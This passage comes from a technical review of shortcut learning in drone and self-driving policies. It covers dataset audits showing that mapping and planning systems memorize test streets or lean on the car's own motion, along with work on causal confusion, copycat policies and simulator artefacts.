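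The other test measured how much results vary between copies of the same network. The researchers trained the CfC with varying rates five times and tested each copy on simulated courses of up to 100 balls. Only two copies did well, passing about 94 balls on average, while the other three passed between 4 and 8. Five LSTMs that also received the elapsed time passed between 1 and 10. On an easier test with one ball, five ordinary LSTMs averaged 95% and the five CfCs 89%. Chahine and colleagues seem to have flown only one trained copy of each network, so their 40 flights per setting measure how well that copy flew, and another copy might have ranked differently.

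### Evidence from other networks

A later study from the same laboratory shows that non-liquid networks can also cope with new scenery. In *Flex*, Chahine, Quach and colleagues (2024) used a large pretrained image-and-text model, without changing it, to describe small patches of the camera image in relation to a written instruction. They then trained a small memoryless network to choose the drone's movements, using 300 demonstrations of flying to a red or a blue ball in one simulated scene.

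In a second simulated scene, the policy's success rate fell below 90% only when purple targets appeared in front of purple walls. These failures happened because the background hid the target, and nothing suggests that the policy was using the background as a cue. The same policy then flew to new objects on a real campus lawn, including a cardboard cutout of a man, with "no notable failures". The researchers don't report the number of flights, so this result is hard to compare with the earlier ones. The system also needed a ground computer, so it does not refute a narrower claim about networks small enough to run on the drone.

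*Flex* also includes a clear case of goal misgeneralization. Simulated drones trained with only a red ball kept trying to reach it whenever it was present, whatever the instruction. The ball's position varied between runs, so the drones were following the object rather than heading for a fixed place. Adding a blue ball to the training data largely solved the problem.

The best test of the original claim would be for an independent team to repeat the woodland flights with several trained copies of each network. Two studies from 2026 compare liquid networks with LSTMs, but neither tests the effect of scenery. In *LNN-Fly*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, so colours and shadows mattered little. In simulation, they slowed the policy's updates from 30 to 8 per second and refreshed the sensor data only at every fifth update. Their liquid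 network and a standard CfC each succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, and an LSTM succeeded in 5. On a physical drone, their network flew through an indoor corridor 20 times without a collision.

This suggests that liquid networks do better partly because they cope better with irregular timing. Timing probably does not explain why the LSTM did so badly in the real flight room, since the drone's 2.6 images per second were close to the 3 per second used in training. In LNN-Fly, an LSTM trained at 30 updates per second still succeeded in every trial at 10 updates per second, as long as it received fresh sensor data.

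*LiquidMPPI* (2026) used networks to predict a drone's motion from its measured state, without camera images. With eight memory units, two liquid networks and an ordinary continuous-time network each completed all 100 test flights, while an LSTM failed 99. With 64 units, the LSTM failed five and each of the others failed one. A continuous-time network apparently didn't need to be liquid for this task, and size made a large difference to the LSTM. These results may not carry over to vision, because the two continuous-time networks in the woodland study that were not liquid did poorly in the city.

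### Racing past familiar gates

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that beat human champions at racing. A neural network detects the racing gates in the camera image, and the drone combines these detections with other measurements to estimate its position. A policy trained by reinforcement learning then chooses its movements. The researchers acknowledge that the system depends on its surroundings, including the lighting, looking as they did in training, and that it can fail if they do not.

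Swift's sensitivity to unfamiliar lighting is a stated limitation, not the result of a cue-conflict test. Since Swift's policy receives position estimates instead of images, unfamiliar lighting would most likely make the drone misjudge where it is. That would be a loss of competence rather than a shortcut, though the two could look much alike to an observer.

*Contrastive Learning for Enhancing Robust Scene Transfer in Vision-based Agile Flight* (2023) tries to make a racing policy less dependent on appearance. It uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give related images similar embeddings and unrelated images different ones. The embedding is meant to capture what matters for the task and stay consistent across scenes. In closed-loop racing tests, apparently simulated, all the methods did very well in their training environment, but only this one could complete the task in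 an environment that was new to its action network. The network that processes the images may have been trained on images from that environment, so the test may not measure performance in completely new scenery.

### Giving the policy less scenery

Another approach is to remove most of the scenery from the image before the policy receives it. In *SINGER*, Adang, Low and colleagues (2025) used a pretrained network to turn each camera image into a heat map showing how well each part matches the name of the requested object. The policy receives the heat map instead of the camera image. They trained the policy on about 1,650 simulated flights in five reconstructed places.

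The researchers then flew the drone in a mock office that was not in the training data, with three new objects. The learned policy came within a metre of the goal region in 23 of 30 flights and collided in 5. A simpler controller using the same heat maps succeeded in 16, collided in 8 and went after the wrong object in 5. Because both used the heat maps, the difference shows only the benefit of the learned policy. To measure the benefit of the heat maps, the researchers would need to train the same policy on ordinary images.

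A heat map can still lead the drone to the wrong object. In simulation, the policy did badly when a park bench was hidden from the drone's starting position. Adang and colleagues explain that the drone may then fly to whichever visible object most resembles the request. This mistake about the goal comes from the matching network, not from a memorized place.

Depth images also leave out colour and most effects of light. *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) reports 20 real flights with a depth-based policy, covering 589 metres without a collision. The team also flew outdoors at night. The drones still struggled to backtrack in simulated mazes, a planning problem that better images would probably not solve.

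Other teams keep the full image and vary the light in training. *Zero-Shot UAV Navigation in Forests via Relightable 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026) does this in a reconstructed forest and shows successful flights through several real forests in different natural light. These examples do not show how often a change of light causes failure. *Skytopia* (2026) measures this in simulation by changing the illumination while keeping the scene's shape fixed. With 1,800 runs per condition, its policy had a higher success rate than the competing systems under every change. Its developers also blanked the drone's preceding state at random in 30% of training transitions, to try to prevent a possible shortcut in which the network infers the drone's command from that state.

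### Familiar and unfamiliar places in recent flights

The newest real flights give no consistent sign that drones depend on familiar places. *GaussFly* (2026) reports an 80% success rate in the indoor scene used for training and 65% in a new one, but the obstacle layout changed as well as the textures. *OpenFlyV2* (2026), a VLA that flies to landmarks named in an instruction, did slightly better at eight new sites, where it succeeded in 127 of 233 flights (55%), than at two sites represented in training, where it succeeded in 33 of 67 (49%). A policy that relied heavily on remembered places should have done better at the familiar sites, unless those sites were harder.

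A policy can also do well in a new place if the task gives it enough visual information. *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026) reports an 84% success rate in a real environment that was not used in training. The drone received a picture of the goal that partly overlapped with its starting view, so it did not have to search for the goal or remember its location.

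*Training-free Behavior Cloning* (2026) describes a drone policy that compares raw camera pixels with recordings of three or four expert flights and retrieves similar moments to guide its next movement. The drone flew a figure-eight course through two gates, where several places look alike. In one failed flight, it repeated part of the route, and in another it entered the lower gate at the end instead of the upper one. Because the policy matches images by design, confusion between similar views is a likely explanation, but the researchers did not change the background to confirm it.

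### Unfamiliar textures and missing images

A study of a simulated ground robot shows why even total failure in new scenery does not prove that a network learned a shortcut. In *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR*, Mahzarnia and Jamshidi (2026) trained four networks to steer the robot across an arena with random obstacles, using two camera images, a LiDAR scan and the direction of the goal. EfficientNet and MobileNet were ordinary image-processing designs. FLYNN-LiDAR copied the wiring of a fruit fly's brain, and SmallWorld had a similar number of units with artificial wiring.

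In the main test of appearance, the researchers replaced the arena's checkerboard pattern with realistic textures. Each figure in the table comes from 500 simulated trials with the LiDAR on.

| Network | Normal images | Cameras off | Unfamiliar textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 85.2% | 44.6% | 0% |
| MobileNet | 86.6% | 56.6% | 0% |
| SmallWorld | 88.8% | 53.0% | 7.4% |
| FLYNN-LiDAR | 96.6% | 64.6% | 58.4% |

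Both ordinary image networks did far better with no images than with unfamiliar ones. The researchers had sometimes blanked the networks' camera and LiDAR inputs during training, so the networks had learned to manage without images but not to ignore unfamiliar ones. Each result comes from a single trained copy, however, so the ranking of the four designs is uncertain.

The unfamiliar textures disrupted the robots' movements, since the LiDAR and the goal direction still worked. But the test does not show that the robots headed for a wrong place. With the LiDAR on, robots using the two image networks collided less often than they had with normal images, and Mahzarnia and Jamshidi warn that a robot can avoid collisions by stalling. The robots may therefore have simply become less able to navigate.

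## Audits of driving datasets

Researchers test much self-driving software on recordings, because testing an unproven policy on real roads is dangerous and hard to repeat. A public dataset usually comes with fixed training and test sets, and teams compare their systems by test score. In a dataset audit, researchers check whether a system could score well without the ability that the test is meant to measure, for example by remembering the test streets from training or by assuming that the car will continue its current motion.

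### The same streets in training and testing

Online mapping means predicting the lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings around a car from its live sensors, without a stored map. If the system saw the same street in training, it could recall the layout instead. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this was possible in the two datasets most online mapping research uses. nuScenes contains 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore, covering about 5 square kilometres. Argoverse 2 has 1,000 drives in six US cities, covering about 17 square kilometres.

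In both datasets, each drive belongs entirely to training, validation (for tuning a system) or testing. This works for detecting cars and pedestrians, which will have moved by the next drive, but roads don't move, and many drives followed the same streets. Lilja and colleagues therefore made a geographic split, which assigns areas instead of drives. The table gives the share of samples that lie within 5 metres of a training sample.

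| Dataset and split | Validation samples | Test samples |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, original | 79.4% | 85.5% |
| nuScenes, geographic | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Argoverse 2, original | 45.0% | 41.9% |
| Argoverse 2, geographic | 0% | 0% |

They then retrained existing mapping systems on the new split. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. A predicted line counts as correct if its average distance from the real line, measured point by point, is below a threshold. Average precision (AP) is high when a system finds most of the real lines and invents few false ones. For each type of line, researchers average the results for three thresholds:

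AP = (AP at 0.5 m + AP at 1.0 m + AP at 1.5 m) / 3

The mean over dividers, edges and crossings is the mAP.

The camera-based system MapTRv2 fell from 72.7 to 26.2 mAP on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. Across all the systems that predict lines, the average loss was more than 35 points on nuScenes and 12 on Argoverse 2. When Lilja and colleagues held out whole cities or districts, MapTRv2 averaged only 21.4 on nuScenes and 45.5 on Argoverse 2. They conclude that nuScenes is too small for training current mapping systems.

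### Memory or a harder test

The test streets in a new split might be harder, so a lower score doesn't prove that the old score came from memorization. Lilja and colleagues tried to prevent this problem by balancing residential, commercial and industrial areas across the sets. On nuScenes, they also checked that weather and time of day were balanced. Two of their other findings are stronger evidence of memorization.

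Most teams train on only some of the recorded nuScenes frames, so Lilja and colleagues added the frames in between, which gave MapTRv2 four times as many views of the same streets, while keeping the amount of training about the same. The extra frames raised its score by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by at most 0.7 on the geographic split. More views of a street evidently helped the system with that street but helped very little with others.

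Lilja and colleagues also found that systems drew roads hidden from their cameras. In one example, MapTR, the predecessor of MapTRv2, correctly drew the edge of a side road that was hidden from every camera, and a lane divider behind trucks and barriers. MapTR uses no earlier images from the drive, so it could not have relied on a previous view of them. After training on the geographic split, it did not draw them. These are selected examples, and Lilja and colleagues acknowledge in another case that a system might infer a hidden line from the width of the road.

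*Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) measured the same effect over 7,941 scenes from another dataset, NAVSIM. It examined Latent TransFuser (LTF), a camera-based system that plans a path and predicts a map. The scores give the overlap between predicted and real map areas, from 0 to 1.

| Map element | Original split, visible | Original split, hidden | Geographic split, visible | Geographic split, hidden |
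|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.634 | 0.594 | 0.538 | 0.396 |
| Lane centre line | 0.245 | 0.263 | 0.106 | 0.073 |

With the original split, LTF predicted hidden centre lines slightly better than visible ones. That is very hard to explain without memory.

A third approach is to sort the original test samples by location. *AerialFusionMapNet* (Lengerer, Pechinger and colleagues, 2026) did this for a mapping system that combines the car's cameras with aerial photographs. On the original nuScenes split, the system scored 87.2 mAP in areas covered by the training drives and 54.0 outside them, close to the 54.7 it scored on a geographic split. But only 283 of the 6,019 samples were outside the training areas, and the system may be unusually prone to memorization because it receives the same aerial photograph whenever it returns to a place.

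Some of the drop may still reflect difficulty. In *MapLightning*, Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested their mapping system on two geographic splits of nuScenes. It scored 45.8 on the older split, introduced with StreamMapNet, and 35.3 on the one by Lilja and colleagues. In the older split, 2.1% of validation samples are near a training sample, compared with 0.9% in the newer one, which seems far too small a difference to explain a gap of 10.5 points. The choice of streets therefore matters too, and memory probably doesn't account for all of MapTRv2's 46.5-point fall.

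### Rankings that held while the gaps closed

Lilja and colleagues found that the ranking of mapping systems barely changed on the new split, so the old test might still have been good enough for choosing between systems. The results Zheng and colleagues collected are less reassuring. The scores on the original split come from the papers that introduced each system, and most of the others come from retraining. All are for nuScenes validation samples, which is why MapTRv2 starts from a lower score here than in the test above.

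| System | Original split | Split by Lilja and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MapLightning | 77.7 | 35.3 |
| MapTracker | 76.1 | 27.5 |
| AugMapNet | 63.6 | 27.5 |
| StreamMapNet | 63.4 | 26.1 |
| DAMap | 62.8 | 25.5 |
| MapTRv2 | 61.5 | 26.7 |
| MapTR | 50.3 | 19.0 |
| VectorMapNet | 40.9 | 14.0 |

MapTracker's 12.5-point lead over AugMapNet disappeared. On Argoverse 2, MapTracker went from 9.5 points ahead of MapTRv2 to 0.4 behind. The weakest systems remained the weakest, but much of the apparent progress among the stronger ones may have come from memorizing streets from the training data.

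A team that relied on the original nuScenes split could also keep a component that does little in new places. MapTRv2's developers found that training it to estimate depth as an extra task raised its score from 56.6 to 59.8, but Lilja and colleagues found no significant gain from this on the geographic split.

### Planning a path without a camera

Remembering places is only one way to pass a test without the intended ability. The usual nuScenes planning test is open-loop. A system predicts the car's path for the next three seconds, and its error is the average distance between that path and the one the human driver took.

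Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, trained a small network without camera images or laser scans. Its inputs were the car's recent path, its speed and acceleration, and a command to go left, right or straight on. Its average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, a full system with cameras. The small network collided slightly more often, in 0.19% of samples against 0.14%, a difference of only two or three samples. The collision measure was also too coarse to separate the two systems reliably, because it wrongly counted about 2% of the human drivers' own paths as collisions.

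Using only the car's recent path as input gave an error of 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration, speed and the command reduced the error in steps to 0.29 metres. The command reveals a little about the car's future path, because it is set to left or right whenever the recorded car moves more than 2 metres sideways in the next three seconds. However, VAD receives this command too.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, repeated the test without the car's recent path, because a human driver had produced it. They also measured how often the planned path crosses the edge of the road. In the table, "motion" means the car's own speed, acceleration and turning.

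| Planner | Average error | Collisions | Crosses road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Motion and command, no camera | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD, cameras and motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, the same with blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD, cameras without motion | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| UniAD, cameras and motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
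| UniAD, cameras without motion | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |

Li and colleagues calculated all these figures with the same code. Figures from different papers may not be comparable because the developers of VAD and UniAD calculate errors and collisions differently, as *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) points out.

The camera-free planner does well because 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where the car's current motion nearly determines its path for the next three seconds. It does worse than both full systems at staying on the road, which the usual scores don't measure.

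Those scores can even get worse when a planner learns about the road. Li and colleagues trained a simple camera-based planner, which received no motion data, to predict a map as well. Its average error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres, although it crossed the road edge less often (2.60% of the time, down from 4.26%). On turns, its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78%, but turns make up only about 13% of the evaluation scenes, so they hardly affect the average.

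The camera-free planner is a separate network, so the test with blank images is better evidence about VAD itself. In that test, VAD's error rose by only 9 centimetres. When Li and colleagues left the images unchanged but set the reported speed to zero, VAD planned to stay almost still, and its error rose to 6.16 metres. This shows that VAD's plans depend heavily on the reported speed.

A planner needs to know the car's speed, but VAD gave too little weight to the road. Like the warehouse robot that continued any slight turn, it extended the movement already under way. Zhai and colleagues call their own planner an impractical toy that could not drive in the real world.

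### Newer benchmarks

NAVSIM was designed to make this shortcut less rewarding. Its developers removed many scenes in which a planner would do well by holding its speed and direction. They also replaced scoring by distance from the human path with a short simulation, which carries out the four-second plan while the surrounding traffic repeats its recorded movements. A plan scores zero if it leaves the road, and otherwise the score depends on collisions, progress, safe distances and comfort.

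*Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) lists a score of 66.4 out of 100 for a planner that receives only the car's motion and a command, compared with 93.7 for DrivoR, a leading camera-based planner.

The first version of NAVSIM still starts every plan from a position that a human driver reached, so it cannot show whether a planner recovers from its own mistakes. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced a second version that tests this without a full closed-loop simulation:

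1. The planner receives a recorded scene and plans four seconds of driving. A simplified simulation carries out the plan, gives it a score s₁ and notes its end point x̂.
2. Before the test, the researchers used Gaussian splatting to render what the cameras would have seen from various positions xᵢ around the human driver's end point. These lie up to 2 metres to either side and at 5-metre intervals along the road.
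3. The planner makes a new plan from each of these positions and receives a score s₂ᵢ for each.
4. The final score is s₁ × Σ wᵢs₂ᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−‖xᵢ − x̂‖² / 2σ²). Positions close to where the first plan ended therefore count most, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.

Cao and colleagues ran 83 planners on this test and in a closed-loop simulator. The test scores explained about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for the best single-stage test. Distance from the human path explained almost none of it. However, these planners received exact information about the road and traffic instead of camera images, so the comparison doesn't show whether the rendered images are realistic enough.

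### Do planners remember the test streets?

Neither version of NAVSIM was designed to keep training and test streets apart. In the first version, 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. Researchers have examined whether location alone is enough for a high score and, separately, whether ordinary planners memorise places.

Löwens and colleagues removed DrivoR's cameras at test time and instead gave the planner stored summaries of images from up to ten earlier training drives within 20 metres of the car. The summaries could show the layout of the road and how busy it usually is, but not the traffic at that moment. DrivoR scored 93.7 with cameras, 91.1 with only the summaries and 72.9 with neither. With the summaries, it drove more cautiously where traffic was often dense, which helped it avoid cars it could not see.

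A planner can therefore score high on NAVSIM without seeing the current traffic. Replacing the cameras with memories lowered scores much more on two closed-loop benchmarks, Bench2Drive and RealEngine, than on NAVSIM. Löwens and colleagues supplied the memories and the car's exact position, so the experiment does not show that an ordinary planner relies on memory.

Löwens and colleagues argue that planners don't depend on remembered places. They removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data and found no drop on the second version of NAVSIM. Poh and colleagues dispute this. They trained two other planners, LTF and DiffusionDrive, without Pittsburgh and tested them on recorded scenes from the first version of NAVSIM. Both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point elsewhere. A planner without sensors lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so some of the drop probably came from the missing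 data rather than from memory of streets.

Their main experiment is more informative. They trained each planner twice, once on the original split and once on a geographic one, and compared the two copies on the 7,941 scenes in neither training set. The original training set often included other drives on the same streets, but the geographic one had none.

| Planner | Original split | Geographic split | Difference |
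|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.45 | 81.39 | −6.1 |
| LTF | 81.02 | 77.19 | −3.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.16 | 89.72 | −3.4 |
| Planner without sensors | 64.34 | 62.82 | −1.5 |

Both copies were tested on the same scenes, so the differences cannot come from a harder test. DiffusionDrive's two copies differed by 6.9 points where a training drive from the original split had passed the same spot in the same direction, and by 0.7 points elsewhere. The copies without local training data lost points mostly by leaving the road or coming too close to other objects.

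Scoring each copy only on its own test set would have hidden most of this. LTF scored 80.7 on the original test and 80.4 on the geographic one, presumably because the new test scenes were easier for it. The effect of location on mapping was much larger on nuScenes, where a geographic split reduced the mapping accuracy of SparseDrive, another planner, by 59% and also worsened its planning.

Training the planners to draw maps did not cause the gap. When Poh and colleagues removed that task, the gap stayed about the same for DiffusionDrive and grew for LTF. DrivoR, which never had such a task, also lost points, though that result comes from a single training run. The remaining disagreement with Löwens and colleagues may arise because Löwens and colleagues used different planners and rendered scenes, which Poh and colleagues did not test.

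This is good evidence that these research planners use memories of places, although the visual features that trigger the memories have not been established. It does not show that any car on the road does the same, because an audit reveals what a test fails to rule out, and a company may use other data, stored maps and further checks. Remembering a street is not always a fault. Lilja and colleagues describe retrieving a stored map as a legitimate alternative to online mapping, as long as the car knows its position and someone keeps the map up to date. But a car that has memorized a street by accident may follow the old layout after roadworks, because no one knows about the memory or can update it.

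### Which tests researchers use now

Mapping researchers have widely adopted geographic splits. Zheng and colleagues use Lilja and colleagues' split as their main test, while *D2HDMap* (2026) uses the StreamMapNet split to avoid scores inflated by memorization. *Uncertainty-Instructed Structure Injection for Generalizable HD Map Construction* (2025) also holds out whole cities or districts. But *MambaMap* (2025) still leads with a score of 67.3 on the original split and reports geographic results as an addition.

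On the StreamMapNet split of nuScenes, the best recent scores come from systems that also use overhead images. *ReSMap* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports 54.9 mAP with satellite images, compared with 45.8 for MapLightning, which uses only cameras. But extra inputs can make a test even less reliable when its locations overlap with those used in training. *SDTagNet* (2025) reports that, with such overlap, adding ordinary navigation maps increases overfitting to familiar locations.

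Planning research has changed more slowly. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) reports that researchers still evaluate imitation-learning planners mainly on their error and collision rate on nuScenes. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, advises treating such scores as auxiliary indicators because they cannot measure how errors build up.

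Some studies check how much planners rely on the car's own motion. *From Forecasting to Planning* (2025) compares nuScenes results with and without that motion as an input. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) still uses nuScenes as its main test but also alters the reported speed to measure how much its planner depends on it. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduces a different dataset, KITScenes, on which planners trained on nuScenes did markedly worse than one trained on a larger collection. Different cameras could explain part of that gap, so it can't be attributed to place memory alone.

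These checks mostly concern the car's motion or general unfamiliarity. The overlap of streets in NAVSIM has received much less attention. Poh and colleagues published their geographic split of the benchmark only in November 2026, and they know of no earlier one.

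## Driving models that do well on recordings and fail when they drive

A planner that extends the car's current motion can score well on recordings because a human driver produced that motion, usually for a good reason. When the planner drives, the motion comes from its own earlier outputs, so extending it may repeat a mistake. Researchers described several versions of this problem before today's driving models existed.

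### Causal confusion

In causal confusion, a policy treats something that merely accompanies the expert's action as the cause of that action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained by behaviour cloning on images that include the dashboard can predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian ahead. When that network drives, the light comes on only after it brakes, so it never gets the signal it relies on to start braking. A network trained with the dashboard covered has to use the pedestrian instead, so it drives better despite having less information.

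De Haan and colleagues used the car only as an illustration and ran their experiments on two simple control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, they printed a number on the screen that indicated the player's previous action. In Pong, the policy trained with the number predicted the expert's recorded actions better than the policy trained without it, but played worse.

They also cite driving results that Wang and colleagues obtained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's recent path predicted held-out recordings better than one that didn't. When the two policies drove, the one with the recent path covered about half as much distance as the other and had about twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely.

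As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs. They let it act with different subsets and kept the subset that earned the most reward. Because n inputs have 2ⁿ subsets, they estimated each input's contribution instead of trying every subset. Tens of trial runs were enough on the two control tasks. But the method needs inputs that separate into distinct factors, and raw camera images don't.

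### Copying the previous action

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) studied copycat behaviour, like the warehouse robot's, as a common form of causal confusion. Suppose a recording shows a car waiting at a red light for 60 frames and driving for the next 40. A policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong only once, when the light turns green. If that policy controls the car, the car never leaves the light. A policy can copy the previous action without receiving it as an input, because two successive observations can reveal it.

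To detect copying, the researchers measured how well a separate network could predict each action from the nine before it. In all six simulated control tasks, the cloned policy's actions were more predictable than the expert's. In Hopper, where a one-legged figure hops, the error in predicting the clone's actions was about an eighth of the error in predicting the expert's. Policies with more predictable actions also tended to earn less reward.

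Their remedy is to train a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, while training the policy to make this difficult. The second network also receives the correct next action, so the features lose only the information about the previous action that the next action does not already provide.

In Hopper, this remedy increased the policy's error on recorded actions more than tenfold but raised its reward from 293 to 683. An open-loop test would have ranked the worse policy first. However, these policies received joint positions as input, and Wen and colleagues had not yet found a significant improvement with images.

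### The car that does not restart

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes a related failure in CARLA, a driving simulator. The policy received a camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "take the next right". In the training data, a stopped car nearly always stays stopped in the next frame, so low speed predicts no acceleration. The trained policies sometimes stopped and never started again. The researchers call this the inertia problem, and they counted a case whenever a car stood still without using the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out.

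The researchers trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the policies trained on more data failed this way on a larger share of trips. Training on 10 hours gave the best overall results in most test conditions.

They reduced the problem by also training the image network to predict the car's speed, which encourages it to use visual cues for going fast or slow. In a new town with new weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty roads, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still failed to restart.

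Researchers disagree about whether to call such failures causal confusion. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that one earlier study attributed them to feedback-driven covariate shift, in which the policy's own actions lead it into unfamiliar situations. It adds that each version of the failure has needed its own remedy, and that no remedy for one version has been shown to work on another. Changing a single input without changing the scene can help distinguish the explanations, as it did with VAD's reported speed.

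### Steering at the next route point

By 2023, the best CARLA policies completed most of their routes, although they had learned from fixed recordings without recovery data. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) traced this success to the way the policies received their route, as a list of points in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. Older policies had received only commands such as "turn right".

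The researchers trained a policy called TransFuser with each kind of route information. For the recovery data, they added a second camera that shifted and rotated at random, and adjusted the correct path to match.

| Route information | Recovery data | Route completed | Departures from route per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | No | 56% | 0.86 |
| Commands | Yes | 54% | 0.99 |
| Route points | No | 84% | 0.00 |

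They then forced cars out of their lanes. TransFuser and another policy, LAV, planned paths toward the nearest route point. The expert's path had always passed through these points, so steering toward them matched the training data.

This helps on a straight road because the car returns to the lane's centre about every 30 metres, before small errors can build up. Suppose the car is e metres to one side of the centre and the next point is d metres ahead. If the car drives straight at the point, its offset after x metres is e(1 − x/d), which is zero when the car reaches the point.

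On a bend, the straight line to the point cuts across the curve. If the lane follows an arc of radius R through an angle θ, the line passes up to R(1 − cos(θ/2)) inside the arc. For a 90-degree bend with a 15-metre radius, that is about 4.4 metres, more than the width of a typical lane. The arc is only 24 metres long, so consecutive route points could easily lie at its two ends. Jaeger and colleagues show examples in which TransFuser and a third policy, TCP, planned paths into the opposing lane for this reason.

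Unlike the corridor robot, which made too little use of its goal, these policies followed their route information too closely and made too little use of the road. This reliance on the route is a shortcut, though not strictly a spatial one. There is strong evidence that route points helped the policies recover, because recovery largely disappeared when commands replaced the points. The evidence for corner cutting comes from selected examples, and the researchers do not report how often it happened.

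TransFuser's design made it more likely to rely on the shortcut. It computes a grid of features describing the surroundings, then averages them over the whole grid before planning a path, which discards much of the information about where things are. In one example, TransFuser's road map, drawn from the unaveraged grid, was quite accurate even though its planned path cut the corner. The researchers replaced the averaging with a transformer decoder, a network that can use each grid cell together with its position. They then added the recovery data.

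| Version of TransFuser | Route completed | Collisions with fixed objects per km |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged features | 84% | 1.04 |
| Features with positions | 93% | 0.55 |
| Features with positions, recovery data | 90% | 0.10 |

The improved policy still needs accurate route points. CARLA provides exact ones, but on a real road, an error in the map or the car's estimated position could make the policy steer the car out of its lane.

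### Simulator artefacts that reveal the answer

A policy can learn to recover by driving in a simulator and receiving corrections, but the simulator can introduce a shortcut of its own. The company comma.ai encountered this while developing openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system for production cars. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, describe a simulator that alters recorded video to show what the camera would have seen from a different position:

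1. A depth map gives the distance to everything in the recorded image.
2. The policy steers, which moves the simulated car away from the position of the human driver's car.
3. The simulator shifts the parts of the image to where they would appear from the new position and fills in the gaps.
4. Another network, which knows where the human driver was a few seconds later, plans a path towards that place. The policy learns to produce the matching action.

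In the altered images, errors in the depth map distort objects, the filled gaps look wrong, and reflections do not move as they should. These artefacts get worse as the distance between the recorded and simulated positions grows, so the researchers usually kept that distance below 4 metres.

The artefacts also show how far the car has moved and in which direction. If it is a metre too far left, it should steer right. A policy can therefore learn to steer by the artefacts without finding the lane, but they would be absent on a real road. Goff and colleagues report that the policy exploited this correlation, and they call this behaviour cheating or shortcut learning.

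To discourage this, the researchers limited how much information the policy could get from each image. A feature extractor network converts images into features, and a second network chooses the steering from the last two seconds of features. The researchers added random noise to the features during training, so each feature could carry at most ½ log₂(1 + SNR) bits, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. For example, an SNR of 3 allows one bit. The total limit was roughly 700 bits.

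The extractor learns to predict lane lines, road edges, the car ahead and the future path, which leaves limited space for details that do not help with these tasks. It also stays fixed while the second network learns to steer in the simulator. But the space limit applies to all information, not just artefacts. Recording a sideways shift of up to 4 metres in either direction, to the nearest 10 centimetres, takes fewer than 7 bits, so this cue could easily fit within the limit if it helped the extractor's predictions at all.

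The researchers built a second simulator around a world model, a network that generates the next video frame from earlier frames and the car's new position. It does not shift recorded images, so it avoids those artefacts, but it has its own inaccuracies. When the researchers commanded a sideways drift of half a metre, the generated video showed only part of that drift.

They compared policies trained in both simulators with one trained only on recordings. They ran the closed-loop tests in MetaDrive, a separate simulator, starting the car with small offsets in its lane. The error on recordings is the average error of the predicted path over 1,500 held-out segments.

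| Training | Error on recordings | Lane-centring tests passed | Lane-change tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 0.361 | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 |
| Simulator with shifted images | 0.369 | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 |
| World-model simulator | 0.394 | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 |

The policy with the lowest error on recordings drove by far the worst. Compounding error can explain this, since the policy had few examples of returning from an offset and the tests required it to do so. It might also have copied its recent motion, but the researchers did not test for this. Artefacts in shifted images cannot explain the failure, because the policy never trained on such images.

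The results also do not measure the effect of the artefacts. The policy trained on shifted images passed every test in MetaDrive, which does not produce its images by shifting recordings, so the policy had evidently learned to steer without those artefacts. Goff and colleagues do not report results for a policy trained without the information limit, so it is unclear how much the limit contributed.

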